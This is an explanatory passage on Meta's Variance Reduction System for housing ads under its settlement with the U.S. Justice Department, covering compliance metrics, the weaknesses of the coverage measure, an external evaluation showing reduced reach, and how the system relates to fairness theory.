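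The system collects the surnames and ZIP codes of people who have seen an ad until it has a large enough batch. It sends the batch to a separate tool, which returns a total for each race. The system adds these totals to the ad's running count and clears the batch. The totals include random noise so nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The noise matters less as an ad runs longer. Over 100 batches of equal size, the count is 100 times as large as in one batch, but the noise is typically only 10 times as large.

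Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as independent reviewer, and the Department accepted it. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta's user database contains neither reported nor inferred race. It also found in tests on artificial data that the measured variance depends on the probability threshold Meta uses for race, which is 50%. Guidehouse considered this threshold reasonable because it is common in research and regulation.

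### What the compliance reports measured

The settlement's targets concern coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below a limit. The table shows coverage for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from the June and October editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| | Target | January to April 2024 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
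| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. In the October edition, Guidehouse calculated the same coverage as Meta reported. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and couldn't independently check who had seen the ads.

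Coverage is also quite limited. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, gives the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. The ad's variance is zero because men and women each account for 100 views, although it reached 100 times as many men as women.

Large and small ads also count equally toward the targets. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so Meta could in theory meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this.

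### Fewer people saw the ads

The political ads come from the first independent test of the system. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. They used half the pairs to test race and half to test gender.

With the system on, the variance for race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs. The variance for gender had much less room to improve, since it was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look close to the target almost by construction. But the system did deliver ads that normally skew in opposite directions, such as ads for a hair product and for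 golf, to similar audiences.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups in the comparison saw less of the ad. The settlement permits this levelling down because it sets no minimum for total delivery. These figures come from ads that ran for one day on a $20 budget, so the results for a large campaign could be different.

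Imana and colleagues found that a simpler method usually reached more people in every group. They split each budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. This resembles running a separate copy of a learner for each group, and it uses race much more openly than Meta's system. The settlement bars Meta from giving housing advertisers options to target people by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using estimated race.

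Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. The effect there seems weaker. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, about 43% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55% to 60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives June 27, 2026 as the end of court oversight. As of November 2025, the court docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed neither an extension nor an early end. It is unconfirmed whether the settlement ended on schedule or whether Meta still runs the system.

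### Equal exposure, not equal error rates

Timmaraju and colleagues say that their goal counts as equal opportunity if everyone in the target audience "qualifies" for the ad, and as demographic parity if the targeting only roughly describes who might be interested. The second reading is more convincing, because living in the right area is weak evidence that someone wants or can afford a particular home. The system equalizes who is shown an ad rather than error rates. Meta can't calculate a false negative rate, because it doesn't observe which of the people who missed an ad would have rented the home.

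Among the theoretical methods, the one by Chzhen and colleagues is most similar to Meta's system. Both learn about groups after acting and steer running averages toward a target. But Meta's system has no comparable proof that it will reach the target, and it relies on noisy estimates of race.

Meta's task is also easier than equalizing false negative rates. In Theorem 2, the learner can't offset its earlier errors against minority applicants because no creditworthy ones arrive later. Meta can make up for showing an ad to too few women on Monday by showing it to more women on Thursday. That balances the ad's totals, but if the home is taken by Thursday, it doesn't help a woman who would have applied on Monday.
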